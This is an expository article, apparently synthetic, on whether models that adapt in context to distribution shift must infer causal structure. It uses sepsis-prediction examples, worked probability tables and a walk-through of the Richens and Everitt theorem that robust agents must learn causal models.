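# Does in-context adaptation to distribution shift require models to infer causal structure?

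## Distribution shift, interventions and learning from context

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution behind a model's training data and the one the model encounters in use. Most models lose accuracy when this happens. Some, including large language models, can recover part of that accuracy by reading recent examples or a record of their own interactions, even though their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same and nobody has told them that anything changed. Researchers disagree about whether such a model needs to infer only the new relation between inputs and answers, or has to identify what changed, or even what causes what in its surroundings.

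### A shift in the hospital

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that estimates inpatients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the risk is high. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts around the arrival of COVID-19. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. The share could have risen because hospitals cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, but the total number of alerts also rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether more patients had sepsis or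 the new virus was setting off alerts in patients without it.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a slower shift that increased a sepsis predictor's errors. The predictor was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 admissions, it missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis than it would have in the training period, and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without sepsis.

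Let $x$ be the inputs (age, temperature, blood tests) and $y$ the label (sepsis or no sepsis). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out the usual classification, which splits the joint distribution $P(x,y)$ into two factors and sorts shifts by which factor changes. Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, the hospital admits older patients, but a patient with given readings is as likely to have sepsis as before. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this the natural assumption when the inputs cause the label. Under label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same, as when sepsis becomes more common but looks no different. A change of mechanism alters the rule that produces an effect from its causes. If a new virus gives fever to patients who do not have sepsis, the same fever becomes weaker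 evidence of sepsis, and a model that still relies on the old relation will raise false alarms.

### Causal graphs and interventions

These definitions already lean on causation, since a fever does not cause sepsis while sepsis does cause fever. A causal graph makes such claims explicit. It has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no loops. The direct causes of a variable are its parents, and the rule that produces the variable from its parents is its mechanism. A causal graph together with all the mechanisms makes a causal model. In the version that Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use, each mechanism is a conditional probability, and their product gives the joint distribution:

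$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $V_i$. Take a graph in which age affects the risk of sepsis and sepsis affects temperature. The formula then reads $P(a,s,t)=P(a)\,P(s\mid a)\,P(t\mid s)$.

An intervention is an outside change to one or more mechanisms that leaves the others as they were. In the formula it swaps out a factor. If a ward starts giving every new patient a fever-reducing drug, the mechanism for temperature changes and the distribution becomes

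$$P'(a,s,t)=P(a)\,P(s\mid a)\,P'(t\mid s).$$

This is a soft intervention because it changes how temperature depends on sepsis without removing the dependence. A hard intervention sets the variable to a fixed value regardless of its causes. A machine that holds every patient at 37 degrees, for example, removes the arrow from sepsis to temperature, so a thermometer reading no longer carries information about sepsis. Richens and Everitt also single out local interventions, which transform a variable's value without using the value of any other variable, such as adding half a degree to every patient's temperature.

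A causal model contains more information than the joint distribution it generates. Two doctors could agree exactly on how often fever and sepsis occur together and still disagree about whether bringing down a fever cures sepsis. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of storks and human birth rates. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and all three causal graphs can produce the same data on the two variables.

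### Why researchers model shifts as interventions

Schölkopf and colleagues treat any real-world distribution as a product of causal mechanisms, so a changed distribution means that at least one mechanism has changed. Their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis adds that small changes in a distribution usually involve changes to only a few mechanisms. To see why this would matter, suppose, ignoring age, that an outbreak doubles the rate of sepsis from 10% to 20% of patients, while the disease itself behaves as before.

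| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P(sepsis) | 10% | 20% |
| P(fever, given sepsis) | 80% | 80% |
| P(fever, given no sepsis) | 20% | 20% |
| P(fever) | 26% | 32% |
| P(sepsis, given fever) | 31% | 50% |
| P(sepsis, given no fever) | 3% | 6% |

The top three rows describe the distribution in the causal direction, and the bottom three describe the same distribution in the reverse direction. The outbreak changes one number in the top half and every number in the bottom half, so a model that stores the causal version has to re-estimate only one number.

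Real changes can be harder to recognize as local when a cause is unrecorded. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) describe a treatment that doctors prescribe more often to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes, the recorded link between treatment and recovery can change too, even though the treatment's effect at each level of severity does not. Without a record of severity, the data alone are not enough to tell that this effect is unchanged.

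Richens and Everitt name two shifts that do not fit the scheme naturally: a change in the set of variables, and selection bias, which arises when the chance of entering the dataset depends on the variables under study. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) distinguishes selection, which changes how people gather the data, from intervention, which changes how the world generates them. Suppose a hospital keeps records only of admitted patients and raises the temperature at which it admits them. Patients' bodies work as before, but the recorded distribution of ages, the rate of sepsis at each age and the temperatures of septic patients can all change at once. In *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026) proved that, under mild conditions, a changed selection rule makes the variables it depends on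 appear to shift, along with all their recorded direct and indirect causes. A selection change can therefore look like many interventions together, so an argument that relies on shifts being local does not apply to it.

### Learning from context

In-context learning is a model's ability to take on a new task from material in its input. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) traces its first systematic demonstration to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Given a few English words with their French translations, such a model can translate the next word in the list in a single forward pass (the ordinary computation from input to output), without changing its weights. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), later work narrowed the original broad definition to transformers (the network design behind most language models) trained to predict the next token.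 The broad definition is more useful for distribution shift, where the context may be a list of solved examples, a batch of unlabeled images, or a log of an agent's actions and their results. In-context adaptation means adjusting to a new environment by using such context, with the weights fixed. An environment is a setting with its own fixed data distribution, such as one hospital; many papers call it a "domain".

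Three other ways of coping with shift are easy to confuse with this one.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on data from the new environment, usually with labels. In-context learning needs no further training, but *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that it can be less stable, depends heavily on the wording of the prompt and cannot use more examples than fit in the context.

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, based on unlabelled inputs. In *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026), each batch moves the weights by a small step, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\Delta_t$, where $\eta$ sets the step size and $\Delta_t$ comes from an objective that needs no labels. A common objective is to make the model's predictions more confident, but this can lead the model to give the same confident answer to every input. To separate test-time adaptation from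 in-context learning, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, do not count changes to the model's temporary working state as updates, such as the intermediate results that a transformer stores while reading a prompt. They do count notes that an agent writes to a lasting memory in response to feedback and later rereads, even if the weights never change. By the definition used here, that agent is still adapting in context.

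The remaining approach is to train one fixed predictor that should work everywhere. The best-known method, invariant risk minimisation, looks for features of the input from which a single predictor does as well as possible in every training environment. Such a predictor is meant to ignore accidental cues, such as the green pasture behind most photographs of cows. Yao and colleagues report that later analyses found the method often fails to find the invariant predictor even in linear problems. However well it is trained, a fixed predictor also gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. In the table above, a fever means a 31% chance of sepsis before the outbreak and a 50% chance after it, and no fixed rule that uses only the fever can give both figures.

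### What the model knows about the change

A shift is announced if the model receives a description of what changed, and unannounced if it must infer the change from data. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. If the doctor knows about the treatment, the shift is announced. If nobody has mentioned it, the treatment is a latent intervention, meaning one that happened but was not reported. Hospital staff often know of changes that their software does not record, though not every such change shifts the data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found that changes in the number of certain blood tests shifted one hospital's data, while an upgraded test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, caused no shift at two others.

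Even unlimited data may not reveal which intervention took place. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) describe a fair coin that, after tampering, lands heads three times in four. The tampering might turn half of all tails into heads, or it might turn every tail into a head and half of all heads into tails. Someone who only wants to bet on the coin doesn't need to know which, because the odds are the same.

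The difference can do more harm when the context is unlabelled, meaning that it doesn't include the correct answers. If the model in the invented hospital sees temperatures but no diagnoses, it can still observe that fever has risen from 26% to 32% of patients. If sepsis has become more common and nothing else has changed, the new rate of sepsis must be 20%, and a fever now means a 50% chance of it. But fever would also rise to 32% if sepsis had stayed at 10% and some other illness had raised the rate of fever among the remaining patients from 20% to about 27%. In that case a fever means a 25% chance of sepsis. The model can't distinguish these cases from temperatures alone, however many it sees, but a few dozen diagnosed patients with fever would probably be enough. Castro and colleagues give a general rule for when unlabelled inputs can help. The distribution of inputs may carry information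 about how labels relate to inputs if the label causes the input, as sepsis causes fever, but it should carry none if the input causes the label, as when an annotator outlines a tumour by looking at a scan.

### The question

Whether a model must infer causal structure to adapt from context may depend on what the context contains, how quickly the model must adapt and how wide a range of shifts it must handle.

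The argument that adaptation requires causal structure starts from the assumption that most shifts alter only one or two mechanisms. A model that represents the mechanisms can then keep nearly everything it has learned and use its few new examples on the part that changed. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) calls this one of the main arguments for the efficiency of causal models, since a non-causal factorization of the distribution has to be revised as a whole. Richens and Everitt go further and prove that a causal model is necessary for near-optimal decisions across a large set of announced shifts.

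The argument that models need not infer causal structure is that fresh data can replace causal knowledge. As Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge, standard learning methods provably approach the best achievable accuracy when they have enough independent examples from one unchanging distribution, and a new environment that stays fixed supplies such examples. Yao and colleagues describe transformers that do something similar within a prompt. After training on many linear regression problems, the transformers read labelled pairs from a new one and predict as if they had computed the ridge regression estimate $\hat w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$, where $X$ holds the example inputs, $y$ their labels, and $\lambda$ limits the size of the coefficients. This formula is the same whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs. One influential account describes such behaviour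 as Bayesian inference over the tasks met in training. In this setting, the context is fully labelled, adaptation takes one prompt, and only the regression problem varies.

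## What a model could infer from its context

The transformers that solve regression problems within a prompt learn from labelled examples in that prompt. A model whose context has no labels must get the relation between inputs and labels another way, usually from an assumption about what has changed.

### One symptom rate, three answers

Let $Y=1$ mean that a patient has a disease and $X=1$ that the patient shows a certain symptom. The numbers are those of the fever example: $P(Y=1)=0.1$, $P(X=1\mid Y=1)=0.8$ and $P(X=1\mid Y=0)=0.2$. In training, 26% of patients show the symptom, and

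$$P(Y=1\mid X=1)=\frac{0.8\times 0.1}{0.8\times 0.1+0.2\times 0.9}\approx 0.31.$$

The model is then used at a new hospital, where its context shows that 50% of patients have the symptom but includes no diagnoses. The task is to estimate how likely a patient with the symptom is to have the disease at this hospital.

If the disease has become more common and nothing else has changed, the new rate $p$ must satisfy $0.8p+0.2(1-p)=0.5$, so $p=0.5$ and the answer is 0.80. But perhaps the disease is as rare as before and false positives have risen, because a pollen season gives healthy people the same symptom. Sick people with the symptom still make up 8 of every 100 patients, but 50 patients now have the symptom instead of 26, so the answer is 0.16. $X$ could also be a cause of the disease $Y$ rather than a symptom, just as high blood pressure can cause kidney disease or result from it. In that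 case, if only $X$ has become more common, the mechanism that produces the disease hasn't changed and the answer stays at 0.31.

| What changed | Sick, among all patients | Sick, given X=1 | Sick, given X=0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (training) | 10% | 31% | 3% |
| Disease became commoner | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| False positives rose | 10% | 16% | 4% |
| X causes Y, and X became commoner | 17% | 31% | 3% |

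All three changes would produce a symptom rate of exactly 50%. Without diagnoses, a model can choose among them only by making causal assumptions about which way the arrow points and which mechanism stayed the same.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, make the assumption behind the answer 0.80. They imagine a pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1% of patients when it goes into use in August and 5% in January. Their method first measures, on training data, how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label. It then solves for the label frequencies that would produce the classifier's answers on new patients. If the symptom itself is the classifier, this is the equation for $p$ above. From a hundred undiagnosed patients, the method would estimate the disease rate at 50%, give or take about eight percentage points.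 It adapts fairly quickly and needs no labels in the context, but it covers only shifts in how common each label is, so it would give the same 50% if false positives had risen instead.

The model can't even infer its accuracy after the shift without further assumptions. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that labelled training data and unlabelled new data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy after the shift only if further assumptions determine $P'(Y\mid X)$, the new relation between inputs and labels. In the example, the most accurate classifier before the shift calls everyone healthy and is wrong about 10% of patients. After the shift, its error rate is 50%, 10% or 17%, depending on which change took place.

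*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) points out that a shift may also be undetectable from unlabelled context. Suppose the disease rate doubles to 20% while the false-positive rate falls from 20% to 12.5%. The symptom rate stays at 26%, but a patient with the symptom now has a 62% chance of being sick. The paper addresses this problem by assuming that only the label and a few of the inputs shift together.

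Such assumptions have to come from outside the context. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) notes that most of its assumptions can't be tested without labelled data from the new environment, so background knowledge of the plausible shifts is critical. For a sensor, that might be knowledge of how the device physically works. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) assumes that the true quantity produces the sensor's reading in the same way everywhere, though the quantity itself may change. This is reasonable for a working thermometer but wrong if the thermometer has started to read high.

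### Four things to infer, and how to tell them apart

The least a model could infer is the new input-output relation, shown in the last two columns of the table. With labelled context, it can do this by counting cases. We can also test whether it has recognised its environment. Suppose that in training, every hospital with an outbreak also used a blood test that gave reversed results. We then show the model symptoms and diagnoses from such a hospital, without any blood tests, followed by a new patient with a blood-test result. If the model has recognised the kind of hospital, it will interpret the result in reverse. If it has inferred only the relation between symptoms and diagnoses, it will misread the result but still be right about patients without a blood test.

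Recognising the environment is more useful, because the model can immediately use everything it learned there in training. But it can do this without knowing how environments differ. A new combination of familiar changes would expose a model that lacks this knowledge. Suppose each training hospital was normal, had an outbreak, or had raised false positives, with the numbers in the table, and the new hospital has both problems. In the context, 63% of patients have the symptom. Diagnoses are given only for these patients, and 63% of them are sick. The model has to predict the risk for a patient without the symptom.

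The context contains no diagnoses of patients without the symptom, so a model can't find their risk of disease by counting. Averaging the risks from the three stored environments (3%, 20% and 4%) can't give more than 20%. A model that treats the two changes separately can work out the right answer. The symptom is present in 63% of patients, and 63% of those are sick, so sick patients with the symptom make up 40% of all patients. If the disease still produces the symptom 80% of the time, half of all patients must be sick. That leaves 10% of all patients sick without the symptom, out of the 37% who lack it, so the risk is 27%. The advantage of treating changes separately grows with the number of mechanisms. Ten mechanisms that can each be normal or altered make 1,024 possible environments, but a model that stores changes by mechanism has only ten changes to learn.

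The model might still not know the causal graph. The calculation above uses $P(Y)$ and $P(X\mid Y)$ as parts of a formula, and a model could learn that these change separately without representing that the disease causes the symptom. A suitable test is an intervention unlike any in training, such as a drug that removes the symptom from everyone. If the disease causes the symptom, 10% of patients are still sick after taking the drug, but if the symptom causes the disease, the share falls to 3%. A model could handle outbreaks and false positives perfectly and still answer 3% when the disease causes the symptom, because it treats a suppressed symptom like one that never appeared. A correct answer is evidence about only one arrow, so showing that a model has the whole graph would take a test of this kind for every variable.

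Training data may not be enough to learn that arrow's direction. Richens and Everitt observe that adapting to shifts in both inputs and labels involves a hidden causal discovery problem, the one illustrated by the storks and babies. Unlabelled inputs from a second environment can reveal the direction if the context also identifies the variable that was changed. Suppose a vaccine halves the rate of the disease. The symptom rate falls from 26% to 23% if the disease causes the symptom, but stays at 26% if the symptom causes the disease. Without the information about the vaccine, a symptom rate of 23% would be as ambiguous as one of 50%.

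### When different shifts produce the same distribution

In these examples, diagnoses would settle which change took place. They would not always do so. Ceriscioli and Mohan represent a shift $\sigma$ as a table of probabilities $p_{ij}$ that the value $x_i$ of a variable turns into $x_j$:

$$P(X=x_j\mid \mathrm{pa}(X);\sigma)=\sum_i p_{ij}\,P(X=x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}(X)).$$

They prove that, for any two distributions, some table of this kind turns the first into the second. Usually many tables do. For the tampered coin, let $a$ be the chance that a head stays a head and $b$ the chance that a tail becomes one. Any $a$ and $b$ with $\tfrac12 a+\tfrac12 b=\tfrac34$ fit the data, so the two kinds of tampering already described are two of infinitely many that fit.

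The difference matters if a second mechanism changes. Suppose somebody replaces the fair coin with one that lands heads 90% of the time, and the same tampering continues. The result is then heads 95% of the time if $a=1$ and $b=\tfrac12$, but 55% of the time if $a=\tfrac12$ and $b=1$. A model that only has to cope with the present shift doesn't need to identify the intervention, but one that must also predict the effect of the next shift may need to.

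Ceriscioli and Mohan's remedy is to carry the uncertainty along. They work with partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a standard model of an agent that acts over many steps without seeing the full state of its surroundings. In an ordinary POMDP the agent keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. Ceriscioli and Mohan add a causal graph over the state variables and have the agent keep a joint belief $b(s,\sigma)$ over states and shifts. After action $a$ and observation $o'$, the update is

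$$b'(s',\sigma)\;\propto\; O(s',o')\sum_s b(s,\sigma)\prod_i T_i(v_i'\mid a,\mathrm{pa}(V_i');\sigma).$$

Here $T_i$ is the mechanism of the $i$-th state variable under shift $\sigma$, and $O$ is 1 if the new state $s'$ fits the observation and 0 if it doesn't. The agent works out how likely its observation was under each candidate shift and gives more weight to the shifts that made it more likely. The belief has to cover the state and the shift jointly because a surprising observation could come from an unusual state or an unusual environment.

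The symptom example shows how well a model could predict by applying the same rule. If the three explanations start with equal weight, seeing undiagnosed patients leaves them equal, because each explanation predicts a symptom rate of 50%. The model's best possible estimate of the chance that a patient with the symptom is sick is then the average of 0.80, 0.31 and 0.16, which is 0.42, although this is wrong under all three explanations. If one patient with the symptom turns out to be sick, the estimate for the next such patient rises to 0.60. If eight of the first ten are sick, the explanation that the disease became more common has more than 99% of the weight.

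This is fast because the model only has to choose from a short list, but it fails if the true chance is not on the list. If the true chance were 0.55, the belief would settle on 0.31, the statistically closest candidate, and more diagnoses would not change it. Simple counting would be slower at first but eventually reach 0.55.

Ceriscioli and Mohan's main theorem states that the value of the best plan, as a function of the joint belief, is still the maximum of a set of linear functions, which standard POMDP planning methods rely on. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that the agent already has the causal model and the set of possible shifts, which the designer chooses. The context is a history of actions and observations, and the theorem sets no limit on how many steps the agent may take to identify the shift. The result therefore shows how an agent with a causal model could handle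 unannounced shifts, but leaves open whether an agent without one could do as well.

### Three senses of "infer"

If a network gives the right answers at the new hospital, whether it has inferred that the disease became more common depends on what "infer" means. Researchers use the word in at least three senses, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

A quantity may be recoverable from behaviour. Richens and Everitt's theorem uses this sense when it describes an agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone who knew how the agent would act under every shift in a large set could reconstruct the model from those actions. For example, suppose a network estimates the probability that a patient with a certain symptom is sick. It answers 0.31 when told that 10% of patients are sick and 0.80 when told that 50% are. Both answers fit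 a symptom that is four times as common among the sick as among the healthy, so an observer can work out that ratio from the answers. The observer could do the same with a giant lookup table that gave the same answers, because recoverability depends only on the outputs and not on how they are produced.

A quantity may also be readable from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the quantity from the activations. In the example, a probe might predict the disease rate after the network has processed its context. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the rate. But after fifty diagnoses, the activations will contain plenty of information about them, and some of it may not affect the output.

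The most demanding sense is that the network uses the quantity to compute its answer. Researchers test this by editing the activations and watching the output. If a network reads a context in which 10% of patients are sick, and an edit changes its internal estimate to 50%, its answer for a patient with the symptom should move from 0.31 to 0.80. In a real case that Richens and Everitt cite, other researchers trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in Othello and found that they could read the state of the board from its activations. When they edited that internal board, the predicted moves changed to fit, even for boards outside the training distribution. Later experiments on in-context learning found latent variables that a probe can read but the network does not use properly.

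A network could therefore behave like a causal reasoner across every shift in a test without containing anything like a causal graph. It could also contain a readable graph that it doesn't use. A theorem about behaviour can't rule out either case.

### Is causal inference more than probability?

All the calculations so far used only the ordinary rules of probability. People have long disagreed about whether causal inference needs anything beyond those rules.

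Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, argues in *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) that the notation of probability can state that symptoms and diseases are dependent, but cannot state that "symptoms do not cause diseases". He therefore adds the notation $P(y\mid do(x))$ for the distribution of $Y$ when somebody sets $X$ to $x$. He also gives a practical reason to keep causal assumptions separate from statistical ones. Initial beliefs about an ordinary parameter usually matter less as data accumulate, but initial beliefs about what causes what can matter as much after a million cases as after ten, unless somebody runs an experiment.

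Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, reply that probability is enough if the model covers every setting of interest. Rohde (2022), in *Causal Inference, is just Inference*, had defended a similar view, that Bayesian conditioning can do the whole job in one step. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' main example is a survey of headaches, with initial severity $z$, aspirin dose $t$ and duration $y$. People with worse headaches take more aspirin. With the parameters that the paper plots, people who took twice the dose had headaches that lasted about 55% longer on average, although doubling anyone's dose would halve the headache. To find the effect of an assigned dose $t^*$, they write one joint distribution over the survey data $\mathcal D$ and an imagined patient who receives that dose:

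$$p(z^*,t^*,y^*,\theta,\mathcal D)=\underbrace{p_\theta(z^*)\,q(t^*)\,p_\theta(y^*\mid z^*,t^*)}_{\text{assigned dose}}\;\underbrace{\prod_i p_\theta(z_i)\,p_\theta(t_i\mid z_i)\,p_\theta(y_i\mid z_i,t_i)}_{\text{survey}}\;p(\theta).$$

The two parts share the parameters $\theta$, so the survey provides information about the imagined patient. The only difference in form is that $q(t^*)$, the rule that assigns the dose, ignores severity. Conditioning on the survey then gives the correct effect without $do$ notation.

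The causal assumptions remain in the choice of which factors the two parts share. Mlodozeniec and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that even unlimited survey data could not identify one graph among those that imply the same independencies. They consider the disagreement mainly semantic, because Pearl uses "statistical" for methods that model only the observed distribution and they use it more broadly. *More on Gelman's views of causal inference* (Pearl, 2019) reprints an exchange that supports this reading. In it, the statistician Andrew Gelman, whom Pearl was criticising, agreed that data analysis alone cannot solve a causal problem. Pearl's remaining complaint was that researchers must also use their causal assumptions to work out which quantity to estimate before estimating anything.

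That complaint has some merit. *Are predictive models enough?* (2026), a statistician's blog post, grants that a good enough predictive model of all the variables contains the information needed for a causal estimate, but points out that somebody still has to know which conditional probabilities to combine. It gives the example of a researcher who estimated the effect of certain industrial chemicals on heart disease while adjusting for blood pressure, cholesterol, blood glucose and weight, all of which may be on the causal path from the chemicals to the disease. The table of three answers shows the same problem, since 0.80, 0.31 and 0.16 can all be computed from one training distribution, and the causal assumption determines which of them to use.

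A network trained to adapt in context across many environments sees samples from the kind of joint distribution that Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend. It could learn to respond correctly to interventions by conditioning on its context, without separate machinery for causal reasoning. The absence of such machinery would therefore not show that it lacks causal knowledge. Its causal assumptions would come from the training environments. If 90% of the shifts in training were outbreaks and the rest were divided equally between the other two explanations, the best answer to a symptom rate of 50% would be 0.74 instead of 0.42. Pearl's warning applies here too, since no amount of unlabelled context would correct that answer if outbreaks were rare at the new hospital.

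The form of the hidden variable that the network conditions on is still in dispute. It could be a bare label for each training environment, a setting for each mechanism, or a full causal graph. A bare label is enough if every new environment closely resembles one from training. If mechanisms can change in new combinations and the context is too short or too poorly labelled for the network to learn the relation from scratch, it needs to represent the changes separately.

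## A theorem for announced shifts: robust agents must have a causal model

The main argument that a model needs the full causal graph is a theorem by Richens and Everitt. They proved that if an agent makes near-optimal decisions under enough announced shifts, a causal model of its environment can be recovered from those decisions. The agent gets a description of the change and the inputs it normally sees, but no examples from the new environment, so it has to adapt without trial and error. The shifts can affect any variable that matters to the agent's success.

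Transportability theory had already worked out what causal knowledge a reasoner needs to apply its conclusions in a changed environment, but only for reasoners whose assumptions all take the form of causal graphs. Richens and Everitt point out that neural networks exploit many other kinds of regularity, which may often be enough for good decisions. Their theorems therefore place no conditions on how the agent works or was trained.

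### The decision task

A task in their setting is a causal graph with three kinds of variables. Chance variables describe the environment, a decision variable represents the agent's choice, and a utility variable scores the result. The agent sees some of the chance variables and chooses according to its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each decision given what the agent sees. For example, a diagnostic program might see a patient's temperature, name a disease, and score one point if the diagnosis is correct. The agent's regret is the best possible expected utility minus its own.

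The proof treats the agent as a function $\sigma\mapsto\pi_\sigma$ that takes a stated intervention $\sigma$ and returns the policy the agent would follow after it.

The interventions are local, meaning they ignore every other variable, so a yes-or-no variable allows only four: leaving it alone, reversing it, forcing it to yes, and forcing it to no. Richens and Everitt use local interventions because other kinds can presuppose the graph being recovered. If temperature depends on sepsis, for instance, nobody can make sepsis depend on temperature without creating a loop. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, which choose among local interventions at random. A drug that cures 70% of patients and does nothing for the rest is a mixture of forcing the disease to "no" and leaving it alone. They also permit shifts that hide some of the agent's inputs.

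The theorem requires two assumptions about the task. First, the agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine its score. Diagnosis meets this condition, since naming a disease doesn't change whether the patient has it, but most control tasks don't. Second, the best policy must depend on the environment. If the same decision were always best, an agent could be perfectly robust without knowing anything about the environment.

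### What the theorems state

Theorem 1 shows that, for almost all tasks that satisfy both assumptions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution over all direct and indirect causes of the utility. The agent may never observe some of these causes. For example, a doctor who could adjust perfectly to any announced change in a ward would have to know how diseases cause one another and how they cause symptoms, despite observing only the symptoms.

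Theorem 2 allows for mistakes. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every one of these shifts, the observer can recover an approximate model $P'$ that satisfies

$$|P'(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)-P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)|\le\gamma(\delta),$$

where $\gamma(0)=0$ and $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small.

Theorem 3 is the converse, that anyone with a causal model that includes all common causes can work out the best policy after any announced soft intervention, for any utility defined on the same variables. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. This direction was largely known before, and Ceriscioli and Mohan use similar reasoning when they plan with a given causal model.

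### How decisions reveal a causal model

Suppose an agent scores one point if its decision, 0 or 1, matches a variable $Y$. It sees nothing before it decides. Left alone, $Y$ equals 1 with probability $p=0.2$, so the best decision is 0. An observer who doesn't know $p$ announces a mixture: with probability $q$ nobody touches $Y$, and otherwise somebody forces it to 1. Under this shift,

$$P(Y=1)=qp+(1-q)=1-0.8q.$$

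If $q=0.9$, $Y$ equals 1 in 28% of cases and the best decision is still 0. If $q=0.5$, $Y$ equals 1 in 60% of cases and the best decision is 1. The best decision flips at $q=0.625$, where $Y$ equals 1 in half of cases. The observer can find this flip point by announcing many values of $q$ and recording the agent's decisions, and can then calculate $p=1-0.5/q=0.2$. The observer needs the flip point because a single decision shows only which option is better, not by how much.

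The general calculation is similar. Let $\Delta$ be the advantage of the best decision under the shift that the observer wants to learn about. The observer mixes this shift with a second one that forces every variable to a chosen value, so that a different decision is better by $\Delta'$. The two decisions are equally good when $q\Delta=(1-q)\Delta'$, so the flip point is

$$q^*=\frac{\Delta'}{\Delta+\Delta'}.$$

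The observer is assumed to know the utility function, which gives $\Delta'$, and can solve for $\Delta$. In the example, $\Delta=0.8-0.2=0.6$ and $\Delta'=1$. A suitable forced state must exist because the best policy is assumed to depend on the environment.

To recover an arrow, the observer repeats the procedure while holding another variable fixed. Suppose $X$ equals 1 half the time, and $Y$ equals 1 in 30% of cases when $X=1$ and in 10% when $X=0$. As with the storks and babies, the observer can't tell from these figures alone whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$, but can tell from the flip points of an optimal agent.

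| Announced about X | P(Y=1) if X causes Y | Flip point | P(Y=1) if Y causes X | Flip point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 20% | 0.625 | 20% | 0.625 |
| Fixed at 1 | 30% | 0.714 | 20% | 0.625 |
| Fixed at 0 | 10% | 0.556 | 20% | 0.625 |

The observer can then trace causes further back. Suppose $X$ causes $Y$, and another variable $W$ may cause $X$. The observer fixes $W$ at 1, leaves $X$ alone, and finds a flip point of 0.676, which means that $Y$ now equals 1 in 26% of cases. Since $Y$ equals 1 in 30% of cases when $X=1$ and in 10% when $X=0$, the chance that $X=1$ must be $(0.26-0.10)/(0.30-0.10)=0.8$. If fixing $W$ at 0 gives a different chance that $X=1$, $W$ affects $X$. To check that the effect is direct, the observer also fixes every other variable except $X$ and $Y$. The observer then repeats these steps for the causes of $W$, and so on until no causes remain.

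The calculation divides by 0.2, the size of $X$'s effect on $Y$, so an error of one percentage point in the 26% becomes an error of five points in the 80%.

Some variables, such as a thermometer reading, affect the score only because the agent sees them. To learn about these, the observer hides the agent's other inputs and examines how its decision changes with the reading.

### Agents that make mistakes

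Near a flip point the two decisions are almost equally good, so an imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Suppose the observer knows only that the agent's regret never exceeds 0.1, and finds the flip points 0.714 and 0.556 from the table. The chance that $Y=1$ could then be anywhere from 23% to 37% when $X$ is fixed at 1, and from 1% to 19% when $X$ is fixed at 0. These ranges don't overlap, so $X$ must affect $Y$. If the regret could be as high as 0.2, the ranges would be 16–44% and 0–28%. Because these overlap, Richens and Everitt's method, which can miss weak arrows but never adds false ones, would leave out the arrow from $X$ to $Y$.

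An agent with that much regret might not know about the arrow. If it ignored $X$ and always assumed a 20% chance that $Y = 1$, it would never lose more than 0.2 under any mixture of local interventions in this example. But it could lose about 0.125 when $X$ is fixed and $q$ is close to 0.625, which would exceed a regret bound of 0.1. How much causal knowledge an agent needs therefore depends on how much regret is acceptable.

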